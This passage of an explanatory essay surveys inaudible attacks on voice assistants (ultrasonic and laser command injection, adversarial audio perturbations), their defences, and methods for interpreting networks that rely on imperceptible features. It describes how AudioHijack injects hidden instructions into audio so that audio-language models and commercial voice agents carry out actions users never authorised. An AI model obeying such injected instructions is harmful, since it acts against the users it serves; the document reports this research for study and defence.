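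Engineers already knew that amplifiers could mix frequencies in this way. To test whether microphones do too, Zhang and colleagues played a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and measured the voltage before it reached an amplifier. The 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both microphones they tested, a tiny one of the type phones use and a larger one from a headset.

Real devices do not follow the formula exactly. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, they measured distortion at 800 Hz and 1,200 Hz. The squared term cannot produce the 1,200 Hz component from a single tone, so other parts of the circuit must have contributed. With carriers below 23 kHz, the distortion was stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and speech recognition failed.

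### Tests on phones and smart speakers

Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack on 16 device models and seven speech recognisers, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. They counted a command as successful only if the recogniser got every word right. The table gives the greatest distances at which the attack worked on some of the devices in an office. The researchers activated the assistant by hand before the tests in the "command" column, and used ultrasound to activate it for those in the "wake word" column.

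| Device | Recogniser | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPhone SE | Siri | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| iPhone SE | Chrome voice search | 16 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

Sources give the maximum range of DolphinAttack as either 165 cm or 175 cm, and both figures are correct. The longest distance at which any device transcribed a command was 175 cm, but no device responded to both the wake word and a command from farther than 165 cm.

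Background noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. The wake word, which is shorter, still worked 90% of the time with street noise.

Hardware mattered more than the recogniser. Among the phones that ran Siri, the distance at which a command worked ranged from 4 to 175 cm, and one phone never transcribed a command. Two phones of the same model, the iPhone SE, gave similar results. Switching one of them from Siri to Chrome's voice search shortened the distance only from 30 to 16 cm. The phones also ran different versions of Apple's software, so the comparison is imperfect, but Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that success depends mainly on the audio hardware.

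Song and Mittal reached greater distances. Using a 30 kHz carrier, they got an Android phone three metres away to execute 50 out of 50 commands and an Amazon Echo two metres away to execute 40 out of 50. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic that covers its microphone.

They also measured how the range changed with the loudspeaker's power. The pressure of a freely spreading sound is proportional to the square root of the loudspeaker's power and inversely proportional to the distance. If a device needs a certain pressure to recover the command, the range should grow with the square root of the power. Raising the power from 9.2 to 23.7 watts should therefore multiply the range by 1.61. The measured factors were close to this, at 1.59 for the phone (from 222 to 354 cm) and 1.65 for the Echo (from 145 to 239 cm).

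More power does not extend the range indefinitely, because loudspeakers also mix frequencies. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, explain that a loudspeaker driven too hard produces the command as audible sound, which gives the attack away. Other researchers reduced this leakage by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers and reached 7.62 metres. (Sugawara and colleagues also write that both of the 2017 attacks stopped at 175 cm, which does not match Song and Mittal's results.)

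### Laser light and table tops

Light can also make a microphone produce a speech signal. Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser beam with the waveform of a spoken command and aimed the beam at the microphone's opening. They tested 17 voice-controlled devices and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised each command three times in a row. The attack worked on all of them with a 60-milliwatt beam. Two smart speakers responded to a 5-milliwatt beam, about as powerful as a laser pointer, from 110 metres away. This was the full length of the test corridor, so the maximum range may be greater. Phones were harder to control, with a range of 5 to 10 metres even at 60 milliwatts.

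When the laser's brightness rose and fell 1,000 times a second, the microphone produced a clean 1 kHz tone. Its voltage therefore followed the light directly, without depending on a squared term.

To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed the beam at its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light can create a current in such a chip, and this signal disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin. The membrane still responded to light. They suspect that the beam makes it vibrate, but they did not confirm this.

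People can easily see the spot of a blue laser, but they would not recognise it as speech. An infrared beam, which nobody can see, also worked in a test at 30 centimetres.

Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sent commands through a table to a phone lying on it. Solids distort such commands because different frequencies travel through them at different speeds, so parts of a word that are sent together arrive at slightly different times. In the paper's formula, speed is proportional to the square root of frequency, so a component at 24 kHz travels about 7% faster than one at 21 kHz. The researchers trained a speech generator to compensate for this distortion.

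On six phones, the median success rate for activating the assistant was above 89.8%, compared with no more than 74% for an earlier method that ignored the distortion. Half of the commands still worked at 113 to 158 cm, depending on the material of the table. Objects on the table, which could block ultrasound in the air, made little difference.

Their carrier was at 21 kHz, so it is slightly doubtful that the commands were inaudible. Speech spreads several kilohertz to either side of a carrier, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the lowest transmitted frequency must stay above 20 kHz. Part of a signal centred on 21 kHz should fall below that limit, although few adults would hear it.

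### The recogniser receives ordinary speech

In attacks that use ultrasound or laser light, the unusual event happens before the device has a digital recording, and the recording itself contains speech. In *EarArray*, a 2021 paper on detecting these attacks, Zhang, Ji and colleagues write that the recovered command "exhibits almost no difference from the audible command".

Measurements mostly support this. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues recorded ultrasonic commands on four phones and had a commercial recogniser transcribe them. It got 10.8% of the characters wrong, compared with 6.88% for audible speech played through a loudspeaker. The two sets contained different sentences, so ultrasound may not account for the whole gap. In the DolphinAttack study, Zhang and colleagues used a standard measure of distortion to compare recordings of the word "Hey" with the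 original. The recording scored 3.1 when they played the word aloud and 7.6 when they sent it on ultrasound. The speech recovered from ultrasound is somewhat distorted, but recognisers can usually cope with scores below 8.

Non-robust features do not explain the attack. A small change is enough to reverse a non-robust feature, but here the recogniser's input changes greatly, from a recording of a quiet room to a recording of a sentence. The recogniser then uses the same patterns it uses for any other speaker. It cannot have learned to use the ultrasound itself, because the digital recording cannot represent a 30 kHz tone.

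Adversarial bugs do not explain the attack either. Such a bug is a quirk of one trained model, but DolphinAttack worked on all seven recognisers, and Zhang and colleagues produced it without calculating anything from any recogniser's parameters.

A more accurate recogniser would be no safer and might be easier to attack, because it could transcribe fainter or more distorted speech. For example, *Light Commands* describes a smart speaker that offered two assistants through the same microphone. Controlling it took 1 milliwatt of laser power with one assistant and 6 milliwatts with the other. Sugawara and colleagues attributed this to differences between the recognisers. The light had the same effect on the microphone in both cases, but one recogniser apparently made better use of a weak signal.

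The microphone is part of the perception module, so a signal that people cannot hear changes the module's output, just as an adversarial perturbation does. But the two cases need different explanations. An adversarial image causes the learned model to give a wrong answer about its input. With an ultrasonic command, the learned model recognizes the words correctly, but the device wrongly treats them as coming from an authorized user.

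### An adversarial perturbation carried on ultrasound

The two causes can also work together. Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change a command while the user was speaking it. Plain ultrasonic commands failed because the phone recorded the user's voice and the attacker's command on top of each other, and the recogniser got 96% of the characters in the attacker's command wrong.

The VRIFLE attack sends an adversarial perturbation instead of a spoken command. The attacker computes the perturbation by gradient-based search on the target recogniser, so that the recogniser will output the attacker's sentence whatever the person says. An ultrasonic carrier takes the perturbation to the microphone, which shifts it into the audible range and mixes it with the person's voice.

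The attack needs both weaknesses. The perturbation enters the recording only because the microphone responds to ultrasound, and it can replace one sentence with another so easily because the recogniser responds to details a listener would not notice. A person who played the recording back would presumably hear the owner's command with some noise.

Ultrasonic delivery also removes the usual limit on the perturbation's size. An audible perturbation must be quiet or disguised, but nobody in the room hears an ultrasonic one, however strong it becomes in the recording. Li and colleagues therefore set no limit, which makes it easier to find a perturbation that works for many different sentences. One perturbation silenced up to 27,531 spoken sentences not used to design it, and another altered 18,956. The attack worked at distances of up to 10 metres.

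### Perturbations in the audible range

Most adversarial perturbations for speech use audible frequencies. The microphone works as designed when it records them, and the unexpected response arises in the learned model. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) makes the same distinction, placing ultrasonic attacks at the stage where a device digitises sound and adversarial examples at the deep-learning stage.

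The survey also wrongly credits Goodfellow with the view that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too non-linear. He and his colleagues argued that the networks are too close to linear. The ultrasonic attack, by contrast, depends on non-linearity in the microphone.

Carlini and Wagner published an early attack of this type in 2018. They looked for a small perturbation δ that would make a recogniser turn a recording x into a sentence of their choice, y′. Li and colleagues describe such a search as minimising

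ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y′) + α‖δ‖

while no sample of the recording changes by more than ε. The first part measures how far the recogniser is from giving the chosen sentence, and α sets how strongly the search penalises large perturbations. In Li and colleagues' comparison of methods, this attack works on digital files but not on sound played through the air. It also requires the whole recording in advance, so it cannot alter live speech.

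A limit on the change to each audio sample is a poor guide to what people can hear. Xie, Cullen and colleagues note in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) that a perturbation can be small by this measure yet clearly audible, or large yet completely hidden by the speech. Speech can hide a large perturbation because of auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds inaudible if they are close to it in frequency and time.

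Later attacks made use of masking. From the original speech, they estimate how loud an added sound could be in each short slice of time t and each frequency band k before a listener would notice it. If T(t, k) is this threshold and P(t, k) is the perturbation's power, the requirement is

P(t, k) ≤ T(t, k) for every t and k

Suppose a vowel raises the threshold around 500 Hz to 45 decibels, and the threshold falls to 10 decibels in the pause after the word. A 30-decibel perturbation in that band is inaudible during the vowel but audible in the pause. A single limit of 30 decibels would therefore allow audible noise in the pause, while being stricter than necessary during the vowel. The masking rule shifts the perturbation to the parts of the recording where the speech masks it.

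Schönherr et al. and Qin et al. both used masking in 2019. In Qin et al.'s paper, listeners still noticed most of the perturbations designed to survive playback in a room, so keeping a perturbation below an estimated masking threshold does not guarantee that nobody will hear it.

Masking hides a sound from a listener without removing it from the recording. A log-mel spectrogram has no step that discards masked sounds, so they can still change the learned model's input, and therefore its output, even though a listener hears only the original sentence.

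This places the cause in the learned model but does not show whether the cause is a non-robust feature or an adversarial bug. As with images, one could test this by training a new recogniser on perturbed recordings paired with the attacker's sentences and checking whether it can transcribe ordinary speech.

Newer recognisers remain vulnerable. Xie and colleagues attacked Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, while a recording was still playing. A language model predicted the next words from the first few seconds, and their system used the prediction to shape a three-second perturbation. The share of words that the recogniser got wrong rose from about 2% to 35.6% in the most favourable setting, which assumed no processing delay. They limited the perturbation to 1% of the energy of the speech it covered, but this doesn't show that listeners would fail to notice it.

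Audio-language models, which accept sound and text and can answer questions or operate other software, have the same weakness, with more serious consequences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested 13 of them with AudioHijack, a method that alters a recording so that a model follows an attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Average success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. Commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft also carried out actions the user had not authorised, and the researchers reported the problem to both companies.

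One model, SpeechGPT, was much more resistant, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because its small vocabulary of sound units leaves an attacker fewer ways to influence it. SpeechGPT converts all sound into only 1,000 units, whereas two other models that work this way have more than 16,300.

AudioHijack disguises its changes to a recording as natural reverberation, the faint echo of a room, instead of adding noise. Listeners are used to hearing this echo. The evidence that people would not notice the changes comes from signal measures, such as the ratio of the recording's energy to the energy of the change. The researchers calculated these measures against a version of the recording with ordinary reverberation already added. They therefore show that the altered recording resembles one made in an echoing room, but not how much it differs from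 the original.

### Remedies for each cause

The table compares the main technical remedies. Where nobody has tested a combination, the entry follows from how the attack works.

| Remedy | Ultrasonic command | Perturbation in the audible range |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone that rejects ultrasound | Removes the cause | No effect |
| Detecting traces of distortion | Works unless the attacker removes them | No effect |
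| Comparing several microphones | Works in tests | No effect |
| Filtering the digital recording | No effect | Removes some perturbations |
| Making the learned model less sensitive | No effect | May help |

A software filter cannot remove an ultrasonic command, because the recovered command occupies the same frequencies as real speech. The device has to block the ultrasound before the frequencies mix. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend microphones that suppress everything above 20 kHz, though this does not protect devices that people already own. They cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a device that already resists these commands well.

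They also propose adding a circuit before the low-pass filter to detect ultrasound whose strength varies like speech, recover the speech from it and subtract the result from the microphone's signal. This should not affect real commands, because background ultrasound does not vary in step with a person's voice.

Another option is to look for distortion. The term ½m² adds sounds that the original command did not contain, like the 800 Hz tone in the example. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 10 clips of "Hey Siri" to tell recovered commands from ordinary recordings, and it got all 14 test clips right. But with so few test clips, a detector that was right only 81% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. According to *EarArray*, a capable attacker can also remove these traces of distortion.

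*EarArray* instead detects ultrasonic commands by comparing a sound's strength at different microphones on the same device. At 500 Hz, a sound wave is about 70 centimetres long, so it bends around a smart speaker and reaches microphones on all sides with similar strength. At 25 kHz, a wave is about 1.4 centimetres long, and the body of the speaker blocks much of it. A command that is strong at the front microphone and weak at the back one therefore probably arrived as ultrasound. The method detected ultrasonic commands with 99% accuracy. The researchers had to build their own arrays of three and five microphones because phones do not usually let third-party software record from each microphone separately.

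Comparing the signals from several microphones could also reveal a laser, because it normally hits only one of them. The devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested all had several microphones and still obeyed commands that reached just one. A wide beam that covered every microphone might defeat the comparison. The researchers also suggest an opaque barrier that sound can travel around but light cannot. It would have to block infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light.

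Liu and colleagues' defence relies on the same microphone flaw as the attack. The phone continuously plays a weak adversarial perturbation on an 18 kHz carrier. If an ultrasonic command arrives on a 21 kHz carrier, the microphone shifts the perturbation to around 3 kHz, the difference between the two carriers, where it disrupts recognition of the command. Without an attack, there is no second carrier to mix with, and the squared term produces only a faint signal from the perturbation alone. If the perturbation is a tenth as strong as the attacker's carrier, this signal is about 20 times weaker than the one produced during an attack.

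This defence blocked more than 98% of three kinds of ultrasonic attack without interfering with ordinary commands, but it has a practical drawback. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz in their attack because children can hear them. *EarArray* cites studies that link constant ultrasound to headaches and nausea, and notes that it can disturb pets.

Training the recogniser differently would not stop a plain ultrasonic command. Adversarial training pairs perturbed inputs with their correct labels, and the correct label for a recording of a command is the command itself, so the recogniser would only learn to transcribe it better.

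A new microphone would record perturbations in the audible range just as faithfully, so the remedy has to change the recording or the model. Chen and colleagues report that simple filtering can remove perturbations that rely on masking, so they left these out of their comparison. Filtering is less promising against AudioHijack because its changes resemble the echo that rooms add to recordings.

Adversarial training could make a recogniser less sensitive to small changes in the audio, as it does for image classifiers, but the developer would have to choose a perturbation budget. A limit on how much each audio sample can change would include some perturbations that people notice and exclude some that they don't. VRIFLE has no perturbation budget, so a recogniser that withstood every quiet perturbation could still fail against it. A microphone that rejected ultrasound would stop VRIFLE without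 any change to the model.

Some safeguards act after the device recognizes a command, so they work however the command was produced. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that a device could ask a simple random question before carrying out a command, because an attacker who can't hear the question couldn't answer it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email. The attack that depended on sending that email succeeded 59% of the time against Voxtral-Mini, compared with 83% and 95% against two other models.

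## What explanation methods reveal about non-robust features

An engineer can explain an ultrasonic command with a circuit diagram. When a network labels a photograph using a non-robust feature, the developer has to look for the explanation in the network itself. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, as long as a model relies on such features, nobody should expect explanations of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their reasoning has three premises:

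1. A faithful explanation names what actually determined the output.
2. Non-robust features partly determined the output.
3. Non-robust features mean nothing to people.

A faithful explanation must therefore include features that mean nothing to people. An explanation that mentions only the cat's ears would be easier to follow but would leave out part of the reason for the label.

The third premise could mean either that people see only noise when they look at the feature or that they could not understand any statement about it. The colour fringes that Doersch and colleagues discovered are nearly invisible, but anyone can understand that a network located a patch within an image by using traces left by the lens. That explanation is also faithful, because the network's error rose when the researchers removed the fringes' colours. An explanation can therefore be meaningful even if nobody can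 see the feature it describes.

This does not solve the problem for every feature. The fringes have a short description because people already understood lenses. Goh's non-robust feature for trucks and frogs was a sum of many weak patterns, and its only complete description may be a long list of weights. A person could read the whole list and still be unable to predict how the network would label the next photograph. The conflict between meaningful and faithful explanations remains for features like this, unless someone finds a shorter description.

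### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how strongly each pixel affects the score for a label. A program calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the image, much as an attacker does, and shows the pixels with the largest values as the brightest. For a very small L2 budget, perturbing the image in the direction of the gradient also raises the score fastest. If a network responds strongly to fragile patterns, an accurate gradient map may look like noise.

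A gradient map shows how sensitive the network's score is to each input, which can differ from how much each input contributes to the score. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the classifier gave the coarse coordinate a weight of 4 and the fine one a weight of 150, so the fine coordinate would be 37.5 times as bright on a map. But at the centre of the positive class, the coarse coordinate adds 4 × 1 = 4 to the score and the fine one adds 150 × 0.06 = 9, only 2.25 times as much. The map exaggerates the difference because it compares the effects of equal changes to both coordinates, although the fine one varies much less in ordinary data.

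Making a gradient map easier to read can remove evidence of the features the model uses. Suppose a network detects the ripple in a row of pixels with the values 104, 96, 104, 96 by giving them weights of +1, –1, +1, –1. Averaging neighbouring values in the gradient map gives zero everywhere, so the smoothed map is blank even though the ripple determines the label. Ilyas and colleagues criticise methods that impose human expectations on explanations because such methods hide predictive features that the model uses.

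Some maps may not depend much on what the network learned. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that many saliency maps, which include gradient maps, have failed simple sanity checks. One possible check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network is sensitive to. If the signal is spread over most of the image, as the race signal in X-rays seems to be, the map does little to identify it.

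### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is meant to explain what a unit inside a network detects in general, and not just how it responds to one photograph. A program starts with random noise and changes it by gradient steps until it strongly activates the unit. In simplified form, it looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) – λR(x)

where f is the unit's activation, R is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

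Because the search has no perturbation budget, it can amplify a faint pattern until people can see it. A ripple of four brightness steps might become bold stripes, but the picture would not show how faint the ripple is in ordinary photographs. If R penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, it would also suppress the ripple, much as smoothing does in a gradient map.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a visualisation can be completely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They took one unit that responds to feathers, with activation F, and another that responds to donuts, with activation D. They then trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that appear during visualisation. With a large constant k, their circuit works like this:

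A = max(0, D – kE) + max(0, F – k(1 – E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the donut term disappears and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0 and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. The researchers gave every unit in the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 a misleading visualisation, and the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

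Few developers would sabotage their own network, so the researchers also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared how its layers responded to the visualisation for a class, such as "cat", and to real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, so the network's responses to a "cat" visualisation and a cat photograph were about as different as its responses to photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third.

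Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their main test covered one network and one visualisation method, so the result may not be as bad for others. But they also proved that, in general, knowing a unit's minimum and maximum activations is not enough to predict its response to other images. Suppose two units both have their minimum activation of 0 on one image and their maximum of 1 on another. On a third image, one unit might give 0.1 and the other 0.9. Someone who knows only the two extremes cannot tell the units apart, and in the worst case can do no better than guess 0.5 for the third image. The proof covers neural networks and even some much simpler functions.

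The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualisations are informative, but one may still be informative about a particular network. For non-robust features, the important question is how a unit responds to faint patterns at their normal strength, and the unit's maximum does not reveal this. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore possible explanations but not to confirm them.

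### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to break a network's internal values into a dictionary of features. If h is the list of internal values for an input, the autoencoder calculates

z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where z contains the strengths of the features, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and φ is a function that sets many of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active. People can then try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied the method to image encoders, image generators and vision-language models, and reports that it finds valid and interpretable features.

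An imperceptible feature could get the wrong name. Suppose a feature measures JPEG compression and most of the heavily compressed photographs in a collection show birds. Someone who looks at the images that activate the feature most will see birds and may name the feature "bird".

The autoencoder could also miss the feature. Suppose the coarse and fine coordinates in the earlier example were a network's internal values. The average square of the fine coordinate is 0.06² + 0.02² = 0.004, compared with 1.25 for the coarse one. An autoencoder that ignored the fine coordinate would lose only about 0.3% of the total average square, even though that coordinate predicts the label best. A small reconstruction error therefore does not prove that the dictionary contains every important feature. Even a complete dictionary might not explain a mistake if superposition causes the features to interfere.

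Small changes to the input can also change which features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on language models by changing one token (a word or part of a word) and comparing the most active features before and after. Replacing one token could leave only 20% to 30% of the original features among the most active, or nearly double the overlap with the most active features of an unrelated text. Even when another language model chose an ordinary synonym, only 66% to 73% of the features remained among the most active, although synonyms never switched on or off the individual features that the researchers were tracking.

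The researchers also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect one property of a text, such as whether it was a harmful request, from the language model's own internal values. The attacks made the probes miss the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed the autoencoder's features without substantially changing the model's representation of the text.

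That conclusion may be too strong, because each probe tests for only one property. Changing a word can alter other parts of a text's meaning, and a good autoencoder should reflect that change. The list of most active features can also change when two features of almost equal strength swap ranks. Still, the synonym results are a good reason not to treat the list as a stable description of what the model represents.

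The evidence for images is thinner. Stevinson and colleagues prepared 10,000 pairs of ordinary and adversarial images, differing by up to about five brightness steps, to study with autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. They call this work preliminary and note that adversarial images differ from the autoencoders' training data.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied blur and random noise in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, these are not worst-case perturbations. They fine-tuned a trained vision transformer on 10,000 blurred photographs. With the strongest blur, its accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the network before and after fine-tuning, and measured how similar the features of each photograph were to those of its blurred version.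 The similarities had almost the same distribution in both networks.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may not depend on a fundamental change in what the network represents. But the autoencoders may have missed such a change. They covered the second-to-last transformer layer, so they would not have detected a change in the last layer. The reported comparison also used features from image patches, whereas the network bases its label on a separate summary of the whole image. Something inside the network did change, because the correct label emerged at an earlier layer after the extra training.

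### Making the network easier to explain

A developer can train a network whose gradients are easier to understand, instead of looking for a better way to explain an existing one. In the two-coordinate example, adversarial training brings the two weights close together, so the fine coordinate no longer dominates the gradient map. At the centre of the class, the coarse coordinate's share of the score rises from 31% to 93%.

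Something similar seems to happen with photographs. Small perturbations can reverse fine patterns, so these lose influence. Outlines and other large structures keep more of their influence, and the gradient starts to look like an object. Stevinson and colleagues cite several studies that found such gradients in adversarially trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to make images that changed what people saw, which is further evidence that its gradients follow patterns people recognise.

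Adversarial training lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the ordinary network was 94.1% accurate on unaltered photographs and the adversarially trained one 87.8%, so the error rate more than doubled. The robust network's accuracy also fell to 14.2% under larger perturbations of up to 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few mistakes with perturbations of that size, though on a different set of pictures. A network with recognisable gradients may therefore still respond to changes that people would not consider important.

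The more basic problem is that adversarial training produces a different network. Of the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, the ordinary network labelled about 9,410 correctly and the robust one about 8,780, so there must be at least 630 that only the ordinary network got right. A gradient map of the robust network cannot explain how the ordinary network labelled these correctly, because the robust network got them wrong.

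Adversarial training is therefore useful to a developer who is still choosing which network to deploy, but it does not explain a network already in use. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' view that a model can be both robust and interpretable only if its developers build human expectations into its training.

### Testing an explanation without a picture

A developer can also learn about an existing network by changing something and measuring the effect. This doesn't require anyone to see or name the signal.

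Researchers can test whether a network relies on a frequency band by removing that band from the test images. If accuracy falls, the network may rely on the band, as some of Wang and colleagues' examples suggested, but it may also be failing because the filtered images are unlike its training data. Removing a different band of similar strength provides a useful comparison. Training on altered images can also show whether two kinds of change affect the network in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that extra training on blurred photographs hardly affected accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa, so the network had not learned a general tolerance for poor images.

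Researchers can also train a new network on altered data, but, as with the filtered X-rays, the original network may not use the same information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that a network's features depend on how it processes its input as well as on its dataset. The paper uses this to explain why networks trained on "robustified" images still went back to non-robust features. A developer therefore can't infer what a network relies on just by inspecting its training set.

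Comparing independently trained networks helps identify adversarial bugs, but the paper warns that this may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs. It also suggests testing a single network by checking whether the wrong label persists after random cropping, rotation and recolouring. This test works only if the network's training included such changes, and the result depends on how strong they are.

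### From a suspicion to a conclusion

Suppose a developer has trained a network to tell foxes from dogs. Its gradient maps show fine speckles all over the image, including the background, so the developer suspects that the network uses something other than the animals. The results in the table are invented.

| Network and test photographs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary photographs | 96% |
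| Original network, finest detail removed | 70% |
| Original network, an equally strong band of coarser detail removed | 93% |
| New network, trained and tested without the finest detail | 94% |
| Original network, finest detail taken from a photograph of the other animal | 35% |
| Four other networks, the same swapped photographs | 36–41% |
| Original network, new photographs of dogs from wildlife cameras | 45% |
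| Original network, the same dogs with finest detail from ordinary cameras | 90% |

Removing the finest detail lowers the network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the coarser band lowers it by 3. The unfamiliarity of the filtered images is therefore probably not the only cause of the drop. The new network reaches 94% without the finest detail, so the filtered photographs still contain enough information to predict the label. The original network does badly on them because it learned to depend on what the filter removed.

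Next, the developer swaps the finest detail between photographs of foxes and dogs. If this detail never changes a pixel value by more than four brightness steps, the swap changes each value by at most eight, which is within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The swap makes the network give the wrong label 65% of the time, which suggests that the finest detail contains a useful, non-robust feature. It also causes errors in four networks with different starting weights, so the cause is probably not an adversarial bug in the original network.

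The developer then discovers that most of the fox photographs came from wildlife cameras, while most of the dog photographs came from ordinary ones. The network does badly on new photographs of dogs from wildlife cameras. These photographs could differ in other ways, such as lighting, but replacing only their finest detail raises accuracy from 45% to 90%. The developer can conclude that the network partly identifies the animal from a trace the camera leaves in the finest detail. People can understand this explanation even though they cannot see the trace, and the swaps are evidence that it is faithful.

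The explanation is still incomplete. The trace could come from sensor noise, sharpening or compression, and the developer does not know how the network measures it. The percentages are averages, so the developer would have to repeat the swap on a particular fox photograph to explain its label. If the test photographs of foxes also came mostly from wildlife cameras, the new network's 94% accuracy could depend on another trace of the camera in the coarser detail.

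## Whether developers understand a module that uses signals they cannot perceive

The developer in the fox-and-dog example discovered that a network was using a trace of the camera, although nobody could see the trace. It is less clear whether this developer understands the network. A sceptic could argue that nobody understands a perception module that uses such signals:

1. To understand a module, a developer must know which properties of the input its outputs depend on.
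2. Some of these properties are imperceptible.
3. Developers cannot know properties that they cannot perceive.

It follows that developers do not understand these modules, provided that understanding requires knowing every property that affects the output.

A well-known definition in the philosophy of science is just as strict. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. In a mathematical proof, for example, these are the steps that help justify the theorem. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of the relevant elements.

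Humphreys applies the stronger term to most computer simulations because their calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow. The sceptic appeals to the limits of the senses, but also needs the stronger term because ordinary opacity can be temporary. The network that Doersch and colleagues trained, for example, was opaque to them only until they discovered that it was using colour fringes.

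Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition of opacity too narrow, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Degrees matter here because a developer who knows nine of the ten properties a module uses understands it much better than one who knows just a single property, although neither meets Humphreys's standard.

Some adversarial examples are bugs that do not depend on an imperceptible property of the object shown. If a network mislabels a cat because of a quirk in its own weights, the developer has not missed any hidden fact about cats. But the developer is still ignorant of something about the network, because the label depends on the difference between the altered photograph and the original. The experiments with relabelled photographs also showed that bugs cannot account for every case.

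### Knowing a signal without perceiving it

People can measure signals they cannot perceive, so the weakest part of the argument is the claim that developers cannot know what they cannot perceive. Most people cannot hear the calls that bats use to find insects, but biologists can record the calls, slow them down and measure how long each echo takes to return. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds came from an object about 1.7 metres away. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may be conspicuous to another bird. Researchers can measure the light the plumage reflects without seeing the colours as a bird does.

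A developer can always measure the features that a network uses by running the network itself, since a program can print the activation of any unit for any photograph. In this sense, the developer has access to every property that affects the output.

The sceptic can reply that measuring a signal is different from describing it. A biologist can work out from the delay of an echo how far away an insect is, because the biologist knows how sound travels. If a unit in a network gives 0.8 for one X-ray and 0.1 for another, the developer learns that the X-rays differ, but not how. Humphreys quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

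*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, a conference abstract, describes a further difficulty in translating a model's output into scientific concepts. To do this, researchers may need theoretical assumptions about the same subject they hoped to learn about from the model. Suppose a model sorts unlabelled X-rays into two groups. A researcher who knows how posture affects X-rays might recognise the groups as sitting and standing patients, but one who doesn't might misname the groups or find no name for them.

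The reply shows that developers can sometimes measure a signal without being able to describe it, but they may still find a description, as Doersch and colleagues did for the fringes. The sceptic can therefore conclude only that developers do not fully understand a module until they can describe the signals it uses, and that some signals may have no description short enough to be useful.

### Relying on a good record

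One could also argue that a developer need not know which properties matter, and that perhaps it is enough that the module has worked well. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) attributes a similar view to an earlier book by Humphreys, who recommended that scientists improve a model by trial and error and treat its inner connections as a black box when they cannot remove its opacity.

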